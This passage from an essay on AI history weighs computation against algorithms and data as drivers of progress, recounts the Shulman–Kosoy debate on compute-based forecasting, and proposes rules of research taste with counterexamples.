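These gains multiply, so we can compare them by counting doublings. For language models, the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is about 14.4 doublings and the millionfold gain from computation is about 19.9, or 58% of the total. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. In logic problems, computation and algorithms have been about equally important. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

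Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by training small networks with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain each. The main exception was the transformer, which they compared with the *LSTM*, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

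They then extended these trends to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from two ideas, the transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. At the much smaller amounts of computation in their experiments, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about a 20-fold gain. The extrapolation to 2023 goes far beyond the largest networks they trained, so the exact figures could be badly wrong.

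*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that the methods still mattered, mainly because they let developers use more computation. Large training runs used to fail for many reasons, such as running out of memory or making corrections to the weights that were far too large.

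All these estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency for one family of models, with a range from no gain to tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, which seem to agree on a halving time of six to eight months, measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

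The measurements partly support both Sutton's argument and the reply to it. Computation contributed more than ideas in most of these comparisons, but the most valuable ideas were those that let researchers use more computation.

### Shulman and Kosoy

Carl Shulman used this kind of evidence in December 2021 to defend forecasts based on computing power. Commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he wrote that AI progress depends on computation, human research effort and time, and that forecasters should give computation "pride of place" because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. He added that many software improvements also came from hardware, because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and make new methods practical.

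Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that algorithms keep improving even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the researchers' work determines the rate of improvement. If each year the same ten researchers halve the computation a task needs, they will have cut it about a thousandfold after ten years. She also asked whether any reasonable amount of computation would let older methods match newer ones, such as the search method of traditional chess programs equaling AlphaGo, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple scripts, competing with GPT-3.

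Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that more computation improves each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which the gains become very small, and that new algorithms mainly help by extending that range. This fits the reversal in chess and what Gundlach and colleagues later found about transformers. Kosoy still wondered why progress should follow a smooth curve when the algorithms along it are so different, and nobody in the exchange gave a convincing reason.

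Shulman's argument is better for forecasting the field as a whole. A forecaster can measure the growth of computation, and with thousands of researchers, somebody will probably find a way to use it. Kosoy's argument is better for choosing what to work on. Extra computation would not have helped someone who spent the 2010s improving ELIZA, even if its growth predicted progress elsewhere.

The balance may also change over time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, divided recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He expected another age of research to follow.

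### Rules for choosing research

*Research taste* is a researcher's judgement about which problems and approaches to pursue before results show which ones work. Four rules of taste seem to follow from this history, but people drew them up in hindsight, and each has a counterexample.

**One test of a research direction is whether its method improves with more computation.** Banko and Brill's simple learning methods would have passed, but Cyc would have failed because a faster computer did not give it more common sense. The test is too easy to pass, though. Hutter's practical version of AIXI also improves on a faster machine, but doubling the computing power only lets it consider programs one bit longer. A researcher therefore also needs to ask how quickly the method improves and how far that improvement continues as computation grows. Small experiments can mislead, since a method that looks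 unimpressive on one computer may be far better on ten thousand. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

A research program should produce intermediate results. A theory of intelligence should let someone write a small program that learns something other programs can't, and the theory should explain why. The Institute had no such program to show in 2008, seven years after Yudkowsky published his first designs.

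Neural networks are the obvious counterexample, because a funder who insisted on impressive results would have abandoned them several times. But the lack of a result should lower a researcher's credence only by a limited amount. Suppose a sound approach has a 60% chance of producing a good early result within five years and an unsound one has a 20% chance. If no result appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, which halves the odds that the approach is sound. Someone who began with a 40% credence should drop to 25%, which may still be enough to justify a small project. Even in their unfashionable years, neural networks learned to play championship-level backgammon and to read handwritten digits with few errors, so a funder who required only modest results would have kept supporting them.

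This rule is harder to follow for an organisation that fears a race to build AGI, since publishing an impressive program might speed up its rivals. The organisation could still run the test privately and decide in advance what result would make it change course.

**Keeping a second approach going protects against the failure of the first**, especially if the two are likely to fail for different reasons. Legg benefited from a mild form of this protection because his forecast did not depend on a single substitute for the cortex.

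OpenAI is a good counterexample. Nielsen quotes Gwern's account of how OpenAI, with much less money and staff than DeepMind, bet heavily on scaling up simple methods. Gwern reasoned that OpenAI could never have won by copying DeepMind's approach, so it had little to lose. OpenAI might well have achieved less by dividing its effort. The rule therefore applies mainly to a whole field or a large funder. A small group like the Institute could have followed it with little effort by asking one person to study neural networks seriously and report when they did something the group had not expected.

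**Elegance is weak evidence that an approach will work.** Nielsen warns that people who would enjoy understanding a problem and then programming the solution tend to assume that this is the best way to solve it. Some elegant ideas, such as Solomonoff induction, are impossible to run, but backpropagation is elegant too, and it became the basis of modern AI. Sutton admitted to Patel that he had always been rooting for simple, basic principles, and he was largely right to. Elegance can be a good reason to try an idea, as long as the researcher then checks how well it works.

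Researchers who distrust elegant theories also still have to decide what to trust instead. Legg turned from AIXI, an elegant theory, to neuroscience, which proved a poor guide to designing AGI.
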